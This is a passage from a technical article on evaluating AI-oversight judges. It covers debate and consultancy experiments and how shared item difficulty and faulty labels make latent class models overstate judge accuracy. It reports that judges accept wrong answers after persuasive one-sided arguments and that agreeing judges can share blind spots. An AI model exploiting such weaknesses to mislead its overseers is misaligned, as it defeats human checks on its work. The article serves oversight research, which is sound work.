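| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 91% → 93% | 13% → 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consultancy | 92% → 75% | 11% → 21% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 86% → 99% | 17% → 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Debate | 97% → 100% | 4% → 20% |

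In this experiment, debate made GPT-5.2 13 points more accurate when it started with a true belief and 11 points less accurate when it started with a false one. These effects nearly cancelled, so its average accuracy rose only from 51.5% to 52.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 showed the same pattern more weakly. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from both starting points, so this polarization isn't a general property of model judges.

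The cells for human judges are small. After a debate, 33 of the 47 judges with a true belief were right, compared with 20 of the 45 with a false belief, a difference of 26 percentage points (interval about 6 to 43). No change within a single belief group was statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of comparisons. This adjustment matters for any table with many cells, since a few will differ by luck.

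When the models were not instructed to hold a belief, their accuracy before debate was much higher, probably because their training data included the facts. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, correcting 13 of 198 verdicts and turning 2 from right to wrong. It lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 85.3% to 78.9%, correcting 5 of 190 verdicts and turning 17 from right to wrong. The evidence for these two changes is about equally strong, although only the first passes the usual threshold for significance (adjusted p = 0.044, compared with 0.068 for the second). Accuracy changed by about 3 points or less for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash.

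The order of the speeches had a larger effect than any of these for some small open models. Llama-3.1-8B, again without an instructed belief, was right in 83% of debates when the argument for the true statement came first and in 42% when it came second. The figures for Gemma-3-4B were 68% and 27%. Averaging over both orders cancels this bias but doesn't remove the variation, so a Llama judge that always saw the speeches in one fixed order would have a very different error rate from the average. Claude Sonnet 4 had no detectable preference for either position.

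### Earlier experiments, and which results have held up

In 2023, Michael and colleagues found the first clear evidence that a judge's accuracy depends on which side the consultant argues, in an experiment where dishonest human consultants deceived the judges 40% of the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024) varied the strength of the argument. According to Recchia and colleagues' summary of that work, judges agreed with the consultant more often when the consultant was a stronger model, which lowered their accuracy.

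Both experiments hid the source text from the judge. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, Kenton and colleagues (2024) used weak models as judges on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic. Carro and colleagues report that Kenton and colleagues found little benefit from debate over letting the judge answer directly when the debaters had no hidden text to draw on. Debate could even reduce accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

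Newer models have reproduced several of these findings. They often accepted wrong answers after hearing a one-sided defence. Opus 4.5 accepted 70% of the wrong puzzle solutions it heard defended, and Qwen3.5-35B accepted 61% of the wrong programs. In these tests, the proposers defended answers they had reached themselves, whereas the New York consultants were assigned an answer to defend. Kenton and colleagues' mixed results for model judges also recurred in the two pairings where debate did not help and in Claude Sonnet 4's decline.

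It is less certain that human judges do better with debate than with consultancy. In New York, debate had the advantage when people argued but not when GPT-4 did. With Claude Opus 4.5 arguing in 2026, judges finished 9 points higher after a debate than after a consultancy, but the interval for that difference was about −6 to 24. There is stronger evidence that debate improved on the judges' own starting point.

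Khan and colleagues' finding about stronger consultants still needs to be replicated. Carro and colleagues used one model for all the arguments. Elasky and colleagues used several, but they paired each debater with a different judge, so we can't tell from their results how a stronger argument affects a given judge. They also did not test whether a problem's difficulty predicts when an added argument will change the verdict. It is very plausible that judges do worse on hard questions, but these experiments don't report accuracy separately for easy and hard questions, so we can't measure how much worse.

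### Worse labels on harder questions

Filling in those columns with an expert's labels brings back the problem of faulty labels, because the expert probably makes more mistakes on hard questions too. Suppose each question has two possible answers. The expert picks the right one on 98% of easy questions and 80% of hard ones, the judge does so on 95% and 65%, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

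$$\text{easy: } 0.98\times0.95+0.02\times0.05=93.2\%$$

$$\text{hard: } 0.80\times0.65+0.20\times0.35=59\%$$

The measured gap between easy and hard questions is 34 points, while the true gap is 30. If $r$ is the expert's accuracy and $a$ the judge's, measured accuracy falls short of the truth by

$$(1-r)(2a-1)$$

which is 1.8 points on the easy questions and 6 points on the hard ones.

Bad labels can also produce a gap where none exists. A judge who is right 80% of the time on every question would score 78.8% on the easy questions and 68% on the hard ones against this expert's labels, an apparent spectrum effect of almost 11 points.

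The exaggeration depends on the labels being less accurate on harder questions. If an expert were right 90% of the time on both kinds, the measured gap would be 24 points instead of 30, because random label errors pull every score toward 50% and the score on easy questions starts further away. Shared mistakes hide even more of the gap. If the judge (still right on 95% and 65%) made every mistake that the first expert made, along with some others, its measured accuracy would be 97% on easy questions and 85% on hard ones, a gap of only 12 points.

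When the expert's accuracy in each group is known and the errors are independent, we can undo the distortion. If $m$ is the measured agreement, the judge's true accuracy is

$$a=\frac{m-(1-r)}{2r-1}$$

For the hard questions, this gives (0.59 − 0.20)/0.60, or 65%. A single value of $r$ for the whole test set would give the wrong answer for both groups.

Automatic tests can also have errors of this sort. An earlier debate experiment by two of the same researchers used BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python programming tasks. Judges appeared to accept 90% of wrong programs after a debate, against 30% when they saw the program alone. The researchers examined the transcripts and traced the increase to faulty tests and ambiguous instructions. One task was to produce a series of dates that included both the first day and the last. The correct output for 1 to 10 January is ten dates, but the test passed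 only programs that returned nine. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten, and the judge accepted them and was scored as wrong.

A review by language models then flagged problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks. That count may be wrong, since the researchers compared the reviewing model with a stronger one on only five transcripts. Even so, the reference labels seem to have produced much of the threefold difference in error rate between argument formats, which would otherwise have been a large spectrum effect.

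The 2026 belief experiment raises a milder version of the same worry, because no domain expert checked its statements. For example, the researchers scored it as true that 3D printing has enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs. A careful reader could dispute this, depending on how much function a printed tissue needs to count as an organ. Some judges in the "false belief" group may therefore have been better informed than the label implies.

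### Items, judges and luck

A difference in accuracy between two cells is a spectrum effect only if the judges in them are comparable. For example, skilled judges might score 95% on easy questions and 75% on hard ones, while unskilled judges score 85% and 65%. Each group loses 20 points on hard questions. But if the skilled judges take only the hard questions and the unskilled judges take only the easy ones, the cells will contain 75% and 85%, and the measured gap will be 10 points instead of 20. Having every judge rule on both kinds of question prevents this.

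The programming and puzzle results can't be compared in this way, because the judges were different models. Opus 4.5's lower specificity after a one-sided defence might be due to the puzzles or to Opus itself. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two in their analysis of judges' behaviour.

One comparison isolated the judge's contribution by giving the same programming transcripts to the larger Qwen3.5-122B. Its combined accuracy score after consultancy was 0.805, compared with 0.692 for the smaller judge. After debate the two were almost level, at 0.837 and 0.833. Part of the 11-point difference after consultancy came from the judge's instructions, since a simpler prompt raised the smaller model's score to 0.774. The same change lowered gpt-oss-20B's scores, partly because it then produced more verdicts that the software could not read. Scoring should therefore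 treat each combination of model and prompt as a separate judge.

Judges also differ in their prior beliefs. The model judges judged every debate under both beliefs, so the difference in their accuracy is an effect of the belief. People who already held the true belief may also have known more about science or read more carefully, so the 26-point difference between the two human groups can't be attributed to belief alone. Each person also judged only one debate, so nobody can tell whether a particular wrong verdict came from a hard question, a weak judge or bad luck.

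A similar confusion arises when the judge influences the amount of argument. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues in which people answered questions with a language model's help. On factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. The extra conversation may have misled them, but people probably also ask more when a question is hard.

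Repeated verdicts make it possible to separate differences between items from luck, even before anyone has graded the items for difficulty. Suppose ten comparable judges rule on each item, with 80% accuracy overall. If every item were equally hard, the number of correct verdicts per item would average 8, with a variance of

$$10\times0.8\times0.2=1.6$$

If half the items instead have an accuracy of 95% and the other half 65%, the average is still 8 correct verdicts, but the variance rises to about 3.6. The easy items cluster near 9 or 10, and the hard ones spread out around 6 or 7. A variance well above 1.6 is a sign that something about the items is changing the judges' accuracy. The cause could be the difficulty of the question, a misleading argument that all ten judges read, or a wrong label, which would turn ten correct verdicts into ten apparent errors.

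Questions must be grouped finely enough to show how a judge's accuracy varies. Carro and colleagues found almost no correlation, at most 0.04, between the correctness of single model judges' verdicts on the same topic, compared with 0.14 for two verdicts on the same item in the example above. This suggests that a judge's accuracy varies little between broad topics such as nuclear fusion and exoplanets, but questions within a topic could still vary widely in how hard they are to judge.

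## Working out the error from assuming one accuracy per judge

The judge in the earlier example, with sensitivity and specificity of 95% on easy questions and 65% on hard ones, averages 80% on a test set with equal numbers of each. A researcher without trustworthy labels could fit the constant-error model to the votes of a panel of such judges. If the judges find the same questions hard, the model estimates their accuracy at 83.5% instead of 80%. It still reproduces the votes perfectly, and it makes the panel's unanimous verdicts look far more reliable than they are.

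### How shared difficulty links the judges' errors

Suppose half the answers to the easy questions and half the answers to the hard questions are correct. The judges don't confer, so on any given item, one judge being right doesn't change the chance that another is right.

Now suppose the first judge rejects an answer that is in fact correct. Judges do this on 5% of easy items and 35% of hard ones, so there is a 35/(35 + 5), or 87.5%, chance that this item is hard. The second judge's chance of making the same mistake is therefore

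$$0.875\times0.35+0.125\times0.05=31\%$$

instead of the usual 20%. One judge's error is a clue that the item is hard, and that makes the other judge's error more likely.

To put this generally, let $s_j$ be the probability that judge $j$ accepts a particular correct answer. It varies from item to item, and its average over all correct answers is the judge's sensitivity. On a single item, two judges both accept with probability $s_j s_k$. Averaging over the correct answers, with a bar for the average, gives the covariance of their votes:

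$$\operatorname{Cov}(v_j,v_k\mid\text{correct})=\overline{s_js_k}-\overline{s_j}\;\overline{s_k}=\operatorname{Cov}(s_j,s_k)$$

The covariance between two judges' votes equals the covariance between their item-by-item accuracies. The same holds for wrong answers, with specificities in place of sensitivities. In the example, the covariance is 0.6625 − 0.64 = 0.0225, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.14 between two judges' errors.

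Variation in accuracy does no harm if the items one judge finds hard are no harder than average for the other judges. Suppose one judge is less accurate on long stories and another on stories with unfamiliar words, and long stories are no more likely than short ones to contain unfamiliar words. Half the items that are hard for the first judge are then easy for the second. The average of $s_js_k$ is 0.8 × 0.8, the covariance is zero, and the second judge's chance of error is 20% whether or not the first one is wrong. If all the judges' difficulties are unrelated, the constant-error model describes their votes correctly and recovers the 80% average.

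### Three similar judges and 1,600 items

Suppose three judges have the same error rates, find the same items hard, and vote on 800 easy and 800 hard items. On average, all three will accept 470 answers, all three will reject 470, and each of the six possible two-to-one splits will occur 110 times.

Any two of these judges agree on 72.5% of the items. Two independent judges who were right 80% of the time on every item would agree on only 68% (64% both right, 4% both wrong). The constant-error model can fit the extra agreement only with a higher accuracy. Its estimate is 83.5%, the accuracy at which two independent judges would agree on 72.5% of items.

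Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, worked out explicit formulas for the three-judge case, which show how the model turns agreement into accuracy. If the constant-error model is true, the votes of judges $j$ and $k$ go together only because both track the truth, and their covariance over all items is

$$c_{jk}=\pi(1-\pi)\,J_j\,J_k$$

where π is the base rate and $J$ is Youden's index. With three judges there are three such equations, and combining them isolates one judge at a time:

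$$J_1=\sqrt{\frac{c_{12}\,c_{13}}{c_{23}\,\pi(1-\pi)}}$$

A judge's rating therefore depends on how strongly that judge's votes correlate with those of the other two judges, relative to how strongly the other two judges' votes correlate with each other.

In the easy-and-hard example, $J$ is 0.9 on easy items and 0.3 on hard ones, so the average of $J^2$ is (0.81 + 0.09)/2 = 0.45. Because the judges accept half the answers in each group, the covariance of two judges' votes is a quarter of that average. The model treats the covariance as a quarter of a single squared $J$ and returns √0.45, or 0.671. This is the root mean square of $J$. It is higher than the true average, 0.60, because a root mean square exceeds the ordinary average whenever the values differ. An index of 0.671 corresponds to a sensitivity and specificity of 83.5%.

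These estimates reproduce all eight vote counts exactly, so no analysis of the votes could distinguish these judges from three independent judges who are right 83.5% of the time on every item.

The model overstates the judges' accuracy by 3.5 points. Treating one judge's votes as the reference labels and scoring another judge against them would give 72.5%, which is further from the truth than the model's estimate. The model also gives a probability that each verdict is right, and those probabilities are much worse than its accuracy estimate. The table shows the chance that the majority verdict is wrong.

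| Votes | Items | According to the model | True, all items | True, easy items | True, hard items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 940 | 0.8% | 3.7% | 0.01% | 13.5% |
| Two against one | 660 | 16.5% | 30% | 5% | 35% |

The model implies about 7 errors among the 940 unanimous verdicts, but there would actually be about 34, nearly all on hard items. Over the whole test set, the majority verdict is wrong 14.5% of the time, twice the 7.2% that the model implies. A developer who trusted the model's 0.8% error rate for unanimous verdicts and used them as training labels would mislabel more than one in eight of the hard answers labelled this way.

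### How large the gap has to be

The size of the error depends on how much accuracy varies. When the judges are alike, each is as good at accepting correct answers as at rejecting wrong ones, and the base rate is 50% in each group, the model's estimate satisfies

$$\hat J^{\,2}=(\text{average }J)^2+\text{variance of }J$$

so a small spread in difficulty hardly matters and a large one matters a great deal.

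| Accuracy on easy items | Accuracy on hard items | True average | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 75% | 80% | 80.4% |
| 95% | 65% | 80% | 83.5% |
| 95% | 50% | 72.5% | 81.8% |
| 95% | 40% | 67.5% | 82.6% |

From the second-to-last row to the last, the judges get worse on hard items, but their estimated accuracy goes up. At 40% they are below chance, so $J$ is negative, but squaring removes the sign. Three judges who fall for the same bad argument agree with one another just as three judges who see through it do, and the model counts both kinds of agreement as evidence of accuracy. This could easily happen in practice, since some of the small model judges in Carro and colleagues' debates scored well below 50% when the argument for the true statement came second.

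### When only two judges share a difficulty

If the third judge is instead right 80% of the time on every item, easy or hard, all three judges still average 80%. The first two agree with each other on 72.5% of items, as before, and each agrees with the third on 68%. Pepe and Janes's formula then gives an estimated accuracy of 83.5% for each of the first two and 76.8% for the third. The third judge looks nearly seven points worse only because its mistakes are not concentrated on the hard items, as the others' are.

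In an oversight study, the constant-error model is most likely to underrate the human expert. If two of the three votes on each item come from similar language models and the third comes from a person with different weaknesses, the estimates will tend to favour the language models. A researcher could then conclude that the language models were better than the expert when all three were equally good.

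The bias can also run the other way. Suppose the first judge is 95% accurate on the items where the second is 65% accurate, and the reverse on the rest, as might happen with a law specialist and a chemistry specialist. They agree 63.5% of the time, while independent judges with the same 80% average accuracy would agree 68% of the time. With the steady third judge included, the model estimates the specialists' accuracy at 76% and the third judge's at 84.6%. A spectrum effect therefore inflates the scores of judges who have trouble with the same items and can lower everyone else's.

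### An even-handed judge who looks lenient

So far, half the answers in each group have been correct. AI systems usually answer more easy questions correctly than hard ones, so base rates of 90% on easy items and 40% on hard items would be more realistic. The judge's error rates stay the same, so it still has no bias towards accepting or rejecting in either group.

Easy items now make up 69% of the correct answers but only 14% of the wrong ones. Sensitivity is therefore mostly a measure of the judge's performance on easy questions, and specificity is mostly a measure of performance on hard ones:

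$$\text{pooled sensitivity}=\frac{0.45\times0.95+0.20\times0.65}{0.65}=85.8\%$$

$$\text{pooled specificity}=\frac{0.05\times0.95+0.30\times0.65}{0.35}=69.3\%$$

The judge seems too ready to accept answers only because the two kinds of question are pooled, and perfect labels wouldn't change that. Both numbers are correct for this batch of answers, but they don't show that the judge is biased towards accepting. It is even-handed on each kind of question, so telling it to be stricter would make it too strict on both.

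Without labels, the constant-error model distorts the picture further. To estimate the base rate, it uses the three-way association of the votes, $c_{123}$, which is the average product of the three judges' deviations from their own acceptance rates. In Pepe and Janes's solution,

$$\frac{c_{123}}{\sqrt{c_{12}\,c_{13}\,c_{23}}}=\frac{1-2\pi}{\sqrt{\pi(1-\pi)}}$$

For three such judges the left side is −0.425, which gives a base rate of 60.4% instead of the true 65%. The estimated sensitivity is then 90.1% and the estimated specificity 69.6%. This raises the apparent leniency from 16 points to 20, although the model again fits the votes perfectly.

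### When latent class estimates must be optimistic

In each of the worked examples with three similar judges, the model either overstated the judges' accuracy or came close to it. John Uebersax proved in 1988 that, under certain conditions, the model never underestimates accuracy. Spencer restates the result and gives a short proof.

The proof relies on the fact that a latent class model sorts items into the two groups that best explain the votes, and the group labelled "correct" need not contain exactly the correct answers. Suppose judges accept 90% of correct answers and 10% of most wrong ones, but one wrong answer in five is a trap, with a quotation so apt that judges accept it 90% of the time. If half of all answers are correct, the correct answers and the traps together form a group with 60% of the items, which judges accept 90% of the time. The other 40% form a group that judges accept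 10% of the time.

The constant-error model fits these votes perfectly, however many judges there are. It estimates a base rate of 60% and a specificity of 90%. The true specificity is much lower, because judges accept

$$0.8\times10\%+0.2\times90\%=26\%$$

of the wrong answers, which leaves a specificity of 74%.

Uebersax's argument generalizes this sum. The true rate of accepting wrong answers is a weighted average of two acceptance rates, one for the model's "wrong" group and one for its "correct" group. Provided the judge accepts the "correct" group at least as often, the average can't be lower than the rate for the "wrong" group, which is what the model reports. The same reasoning applies to rejecting correct answers. The result needs two conditions:

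- The judge must do no worse than chance at telling the model's two groups apart. Researchers can check this from the estimates.
- Once we know which of the model's groups an item belongs to, knowing whether its answer is really correct must tell us nothing more about how the judges will vote.

*Validity Inferences from Interobserver Agreement* (Uebersax, 1989), a RAND Corporation note, says that such estimates either measure raters' accuracy directly or give an upper bound on it, depending on how the raters reach their decisions.

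The result concerns error rates, and Spencer warns against using it to conclude much about the number of errors of each kind. In the trap example, the model overestimates the number of correct answers, so it implies that judges wrongly reject correct answers on 6% of all items, when the true figure is 5%. It also implies that they accept incorrect answers on 4% of all items, when the true figure is 13%.

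Differences in difficulty generally break the second condition. In the example with equal numbers of easy and hard items, each judge accepts 80% of correct answers. To match that rate, 94.7% of the correct answers would have to be in the model's "correct" group. But all three judges together accept 56.6% of correct answers, and matching that rate would require 97.1%. No single share matches both rates, so the condition fails. The model's estimate is still too high in this example, but Uebersax's theorem doesn't explain why.

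Spencer extended the theorem to models that allow for differences between items. The extension covers an unobserved effect, such as a difficulty nobody has measured, as long as that effect is unrelated to the truth and to the model's groups, and Uebersax's two conditions hold at each level of it. It also covers measured characteristics, such as a difficulty stratum, but then the guarantee becomes weaker. Let $f_x$ be the model's estimate of how often a judge accepts "wrong" items in stratum $x$. Let $q_x$ be the share of the model's "correct" items that fall in that stratum, and $r_x$ the share of its "wrong" items. Spencer's bound is

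$$\text{true false acceptance rate}\;\geq\;\text{model's rate}+\min(0,A),\qquad A=\sum_x f_x\,(q_x-r_x)$$

If easy and hard items have the same base rate, $q_x$ and $r_x$ are equal, $A$ is zero, and the model can only understate false acceptances. With the base rates of 90% and 40% from the leniency example, $A$ is about −0.16. The model's false acceptance rate could then be up to 16 points too high without contradicting the theorem, so its specificity would no longer be a guaranteed upper bound. Its sensitivity would still be an upper bound, because the matching term for rejected correct answers is positive.

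Spencer applied the bound to 271 American criminal trials in which the trial judge and the jury each gave a verdict and rated the strength of the evidence. Under the model, juries convicted an estimated 25% of defendants who should have been acquitted, and trial judges convicted an estimated 37%. For juries $A$ was −0.003, so the 25% is probably an underestimate if the theorem's conditions hold. For trial judges $A$ was −0.18, and the 37% could be too high or too low. The trials were a convenience sample from four jurisdictions, so these rates don't describe American courts in general.

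One of Spencer's conditions is especially doubtful for oversight. Within each of the model's groups, truly correct and truly wrong answers must have the same mix of difficulties. But a wrong answer that a whole panel accepts as correct is much more likely to come from a hard question. Spencer constructed an extreme, artificial case in which this condition fails and the model estimates a false acceptance rate near 100% when the true rate is about 50%. A journal version of the paper appeared as *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Diagnostic and Other Classifiers* (2012).

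### Three hearing tests and a gold standard

Pepe and Janes checked the constant-error model using the results of three hearing tests on 666 people, along with a gold standard, a measurement accurate enough to treat as the person's real condition. They fitted the model to the three tests alone, then compared its results with the gold standard.

The model estimated that the first test wrongly flagged 12.9% of people with normal hearing, when the gold standard rate was 40.1%. It also overestimated that test's sensitivity, at 84% instead of 66%. For the other two tests, it estimated false-positive rates of 13% and 31%, compared with 36% and 54% under the gold standard. It overestimated the share of people with impaired hearing too, at 54% instead of 42%.

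The model's probabilities for individual people show where it was wrong. The table combines the patterns with one positive result into one group and those with two into another.

| Positive results | People | Chance of impairment, according to the model | Share actually impaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 162 | 0.9% | 23% |
| One | 145 | 16% | 30% |
| Two | 152 | 83% | 42% |
| Three | 207 | 99.2% | 63% |

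When all three tests agreed, the model put the probability of impaired hearing close to 0 or 1. But 76 of the 207 people with three positive results had normal hearing, and 38 of the 162 with no positive results had impaired hearing. Based on the model's probabilities, one would diagnose impairment whenever at least two tests were positive. That rule would have flagged 42% of people with normal hearing and missed 30% of those with impaired hearing.

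All three tests gave the same result for 55% of people, whereas independent tests with the true error rates would have done so for about 29%. The covariance between the first two tests was 0.111. Based on the published figures, their true sensitivities and specificities account for about 0.017 of this, or 15%, which is the part due to hearing loss. The constant-error model attributed all of it to hearing loss.

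These errors are much larger than the 3.5 points in the easy-and-hard example, partly because the tests were poor, and the same amount of shared error distorts the estimates more when the tests are less accurate. The first test's true accuracy was 63%. It agreed with the second test on 72% of people, so the naive approach of treating agreement as accuracy would have been off by 9 points, while the model's implied accuracy of 85% was off by 22.

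The data do not show why the tests erred together. Some people may have been hard to classify, which would be a spectrum effect, or something about the testing session may have affected all three results. Errors in the gold standard could also explain some of the gap.

Spencer describes a survey that produced a similar error with a more familiar cause. Frauke Kreuter and colleagues asked 954 University of Maryland graduates whether they had ever received a D or an F, whether they had ever received an unsatisfactory or failing grade, and what their worst grade had been. The latent class model estimated that the D-or-F question missed 2.1% of the graduates who had received such grades, and that the worst-grade question missed 1.2%. According to the university's records, the questions missed 26.2% and 25.0%.

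A graduate who has forgotten a D, or would rather not mention it, will probably deny it however the question is worded. The model treated consistent denial as evidence of a clean record. Its estimates of the opposite error were much better, within a point of the records on all three questions, since few people claim a bad grade they never had. Averaging the two kinds of error would have hidden this difference, so it is worth checking separately whether judges tend to accept the same wrong answers and whether they tend to reject the same correct ones.

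Pepe and Janes strongly advised against using latent class analysis with only three tests. In the journal version of their paper, *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), they concluded that users must carefully justify their assumptions about dependence, partly from knowledge of how the tests produce their results. For oversight, the equivalent would be knowledge of how judges reach verdicts.

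### More states than the model allows

The easy-and-hard example has four kinds of item, because a correct answer can be easy or hard to accept and a wrong one easy or hard to reject. The constant-error model allows only two. *On the robustness of latent class models for diagnostic testing* (Schofield, Maze and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens with a similar mismatch in medicine, when patients fall into more than two underlying states but the analyst fits a model with only two. The study was motivated by an evaluation in Tanzania of rapid tests for leptospirosis, a bacterial infection.

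They found that the extra states could substantially bias sensitivity, specificity and prevalence, and that goodness-of-fit tests would not routinely detect them. In the trap example, the tests would detect nothing even with a hundred judges, because trap answers and correct answers produce identical votes.

Collecting more items doesn't help much either. *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* reports simulations in which an unobserved trait of each patient shifted the error rates of all the tests together, much as difficulty does for judges. Raising the sample size to 5,000 nearly halved the average bias of models that allowed pairs of tests to err together, but it left the constant-error model's bias almost unchanged. For that model, a larger sample mainly narrows the confidence interval around the wrong number. With 1,600 items and three similar judges,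 the interval around 83.5% could easily exclude the true 80%.

Subtracting a few points from every score won't correct the problem either, because some scores may already be too low. In *Estimating Diagnostic Error without a Gold Standard*, Erosheva and Joutard simulated populations in which some sick people tested positive on every test and some healthy people tested negative on every test, while the tests could misclassify everyone else. Such very clear cases are also a spectrum effect. With large samples, the standard latent class model and three more elaborate ones all tended to underestimate the tests' sensitivity (their ability to detect disease) and overestimate their specificity.

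## Choosing a difficulty measure and fitting the model within strata

The constant-error model overestimated the judges' accuracy in the running example because it pooled easy items, on which they were 95% accurate, with hard items, on which they were 65% accurate. If we could separate the two kinds of item beforehand, we could fit the model to each and get the right accuracies from the same votes. On average, the three judges would unanimously accept 343 of the 800 easy items and unanimously reject another 343, and each of the six two-to-one splits would occur 19 times. On the 800 hard items, they would unanimously accept 127 and unanimously reject 127, and each split would occur 91 times. Any two judges therefore agree on 90.5% of the easy items and 54.5% of the hard ones, and from these rates the model estimates accuracies of 95% and 65%.

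The two groups are difficulty strata, and we treat accuracy as constant within each. We can fit the model to each stratum without new mathematics, so most of the work is finding a good way to sort the items.

### Sorting items without using the votes

Classifying items as easy when the judges agree and hard when they split can create the appearance of a spectrum effect where none exists. Suppose three independent judges are each right 80% of the time on every item. They will be unanimous on 52% of items, and 98.5% of those unanimous verdicts will be right. On the remaining items, each judge will be right only 60% of the time. Accuracy appears to vary by almost 40 points, although no item is harder than any other and only luck separates the two groups. A latent class model fitted to the unanimous items would also estimate every judge's error rate as zero, because the judges never disagree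 on those items.

Many difficulty measures count how often people or models match an answer key. That key may be the expert's label, which is also one of the votes and whose error rate we want to estimate. When the expert is wrong and the solvers are right, the item looks hard, so the expert's mistakes collect in the hard stratum whatever caused them. Measuring how often the solvers agree with one another avoids the key, but it fails to identify questions as hard when they mislead all the solvers in the same way.

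Researchers should also choose the measure and its cut-off before they see any verdicts. If they try several combinations, one may well show a large spectrum effect by chance.

Finally, the measure has to reflect what is hard for the judge being scored. A poorly matched measure removes only part of the overestimate, because each stratum still contains a mixture of easy and hard items. If a measure puts one item in five into the wrong stratum in the running example, the judges' true accuracy is 89% in the "easy" stratum and 71% in the "hard" one, but the model estimates 90.8% and 74.2%. Averaged over the two strata, the overestimate falls only from 3.5 points to 2.5.

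### Hurried readers and skilled non-experts

The New York debate experiment took its questions from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a data set with a built-in difficulty measure. Five readers saw each question and its four possible answers, then had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and 5 more to choose. A question counts as hard if most of these readers got it wrong. The hard subset contains 3,360 of the 6,737 questions.

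The hard questions were also harder for readers with unlimited time. When three new readers answered a sample of 367 questions, their majority answer matched the key on 97.0% of the easy questions and 89.1% of the hard ones. Errors in the key may account for part of this gap, since individual readers were slightly less likely to call a hard question answerable and unambiguous (92.8%, against 95.1% for easy ones).

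The best model of the time scored 55.4% overall and 46.7% on the hard subset. Models that saw only the question and the answers also did worse on the hard subset. So part of the difficulty seems to come from tempting wrong answers, which could also mislead a debate judge who never reads the story.

Five readers are too few to classify a single question reliably. If 60% of hurried readers would get a question right, there is a 32% chance that most of a group of five will get it wrong. More readers would help, and so would leaving out questions close to the cut-off.

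Hurried readers also fail because they can't find the right passage in time. This may not affect a judge, since a debater can find the passage and quote it. Michael and colleagues dealt with this by keeping only questions that untimed readers had marked as needing more than one or two sentences of context, which a single quotation was unlikely to settle. That rating is closer to what a debate judge faces, but readers hardly agreed on it. Pang and colleagues report a median agreement of 0.12, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Michael and colleagues also used only hard questions, so their data contain no easy stratum for comparison.

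Another measure of difficulty is the gap in accuracy between experts and skilled non-experts on GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), non-experts averaged 34% after more than half an hour with unrestricted web access, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Experts in the relevant field averaged 65%, or 74% after discounting questions they later identified as flawed.

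If non-experts fail a question, it may be hard or its answer key may be wrong, and the experts' answers help show which. The Diamond subset of GPQA keeps the 198 questions that both experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. It is a good source of hard questions with fairly trustworthy labels, but it has no easy ones. To build strata, a researcher could start from all the GPQA questions that both experts got right and group them by how many non-experts also got them right.

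Non-experts' success is probably the most relevant of these measures for a human judge without specialist knowledge, although the non-experts worked alone and a judge also reads an argument.

### Do people and models find the same items hard?

The easiest difficulty measure to obtain is the share of AI models that solve a question. These models should be different from the judges and debaters, and should preferably come from several developers. *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (2026) warns that one model's errors reflect both the item's difficulty and the model's weaknesses. If the model is closely related to the judge, its errors also nearly duplicate the judge's votes.

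Model solve rates may work for model judges, but they are a doubtful measure of what people find hard. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) compared difficulty estimated from models' answers with several human measures. The correlations were positive but weak on ARC, a set of school science questions (unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles), and mostly absent or negative on MMLU-Pro, a set of harder exam questions.

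Human and model difficulty match more closely on word puzzles. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch puzzles, the accuracy of the model Aya Expanse 32B rose from 18% on puzzles that all three human solvers missed to 47% on those that all three solved. But the strongest model tested, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that every human solver missed. In *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), models' scores on spelling puzzles correlated at 0.46 with one another on average and at 0.28 to 0.42 with human difficulty. The paper cautions that the correlations between models are inflated because they used whole puzzles, while the human comparison used single words.

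All these studies concern answering questions, and the evidence for a shared difficulty scale is even weaker for judging answers. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of AI grading of short answers, found no reliable link between how well human graders agreed with each other on a question and how well models agreed with the humans.

*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) studied judging directly, using SummEval, a collection of 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles. Eight people, three of them experts, had rated each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, fluency, relevance and consistency (agreement with the source article). Cong and colleagues had 17 small open-weight models, with 0.8 to 14 billion parameters, rate the summaries on the same four qualities and scale.

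The researchers then fitted a rating model to each panel's ratings separately. It predicts each rating from the quality of the summary, the severity of the rater, the severity of the dimension and the thresholds between the five grades. They defined the residual hardness of a summary on a given dimension as the average distance between its actual and predicted ratings. Across the 6,400 combinations of summary and dimension, residual hardness for the human panel and the model panel correlated at only 0.145. The two panels' estimates of summary quality correlated at 0.372.

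Using better raters didn't close the gap. With only the three human experts and the seven models of at least 7 billion parameters, the rank correlation rose to 0.69 for quality but was 0.09 for residual hardness. The mismatch also differed between consistency and coherence. Cong and colleagues called a unit hard for a panel if its residual hardness was above that panel's median. By this standard, 75% of consistency ratings were hard for the models and 51% for people. For coherence, the figures were 35% and 57%.

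Residual hardness doesn't measure the kind of difficulty we need for strata, as Cong and colleagues stress. It is calculated without information about which ratings were correct. The rating model also gives each summary a single quality score for all four dimensions. For a fluent, well-organized summary with one glaring falsehood, the model may predict a 4 for consistency. If every rater notices the falsehood and gives a 1, residual hardness is high even though nobody found the item hard. If the falsehood is subtle and every rater misses it, the ratings match the prediction and residual hardness is low, even though this is the kind of item oversight researchers most need to find.

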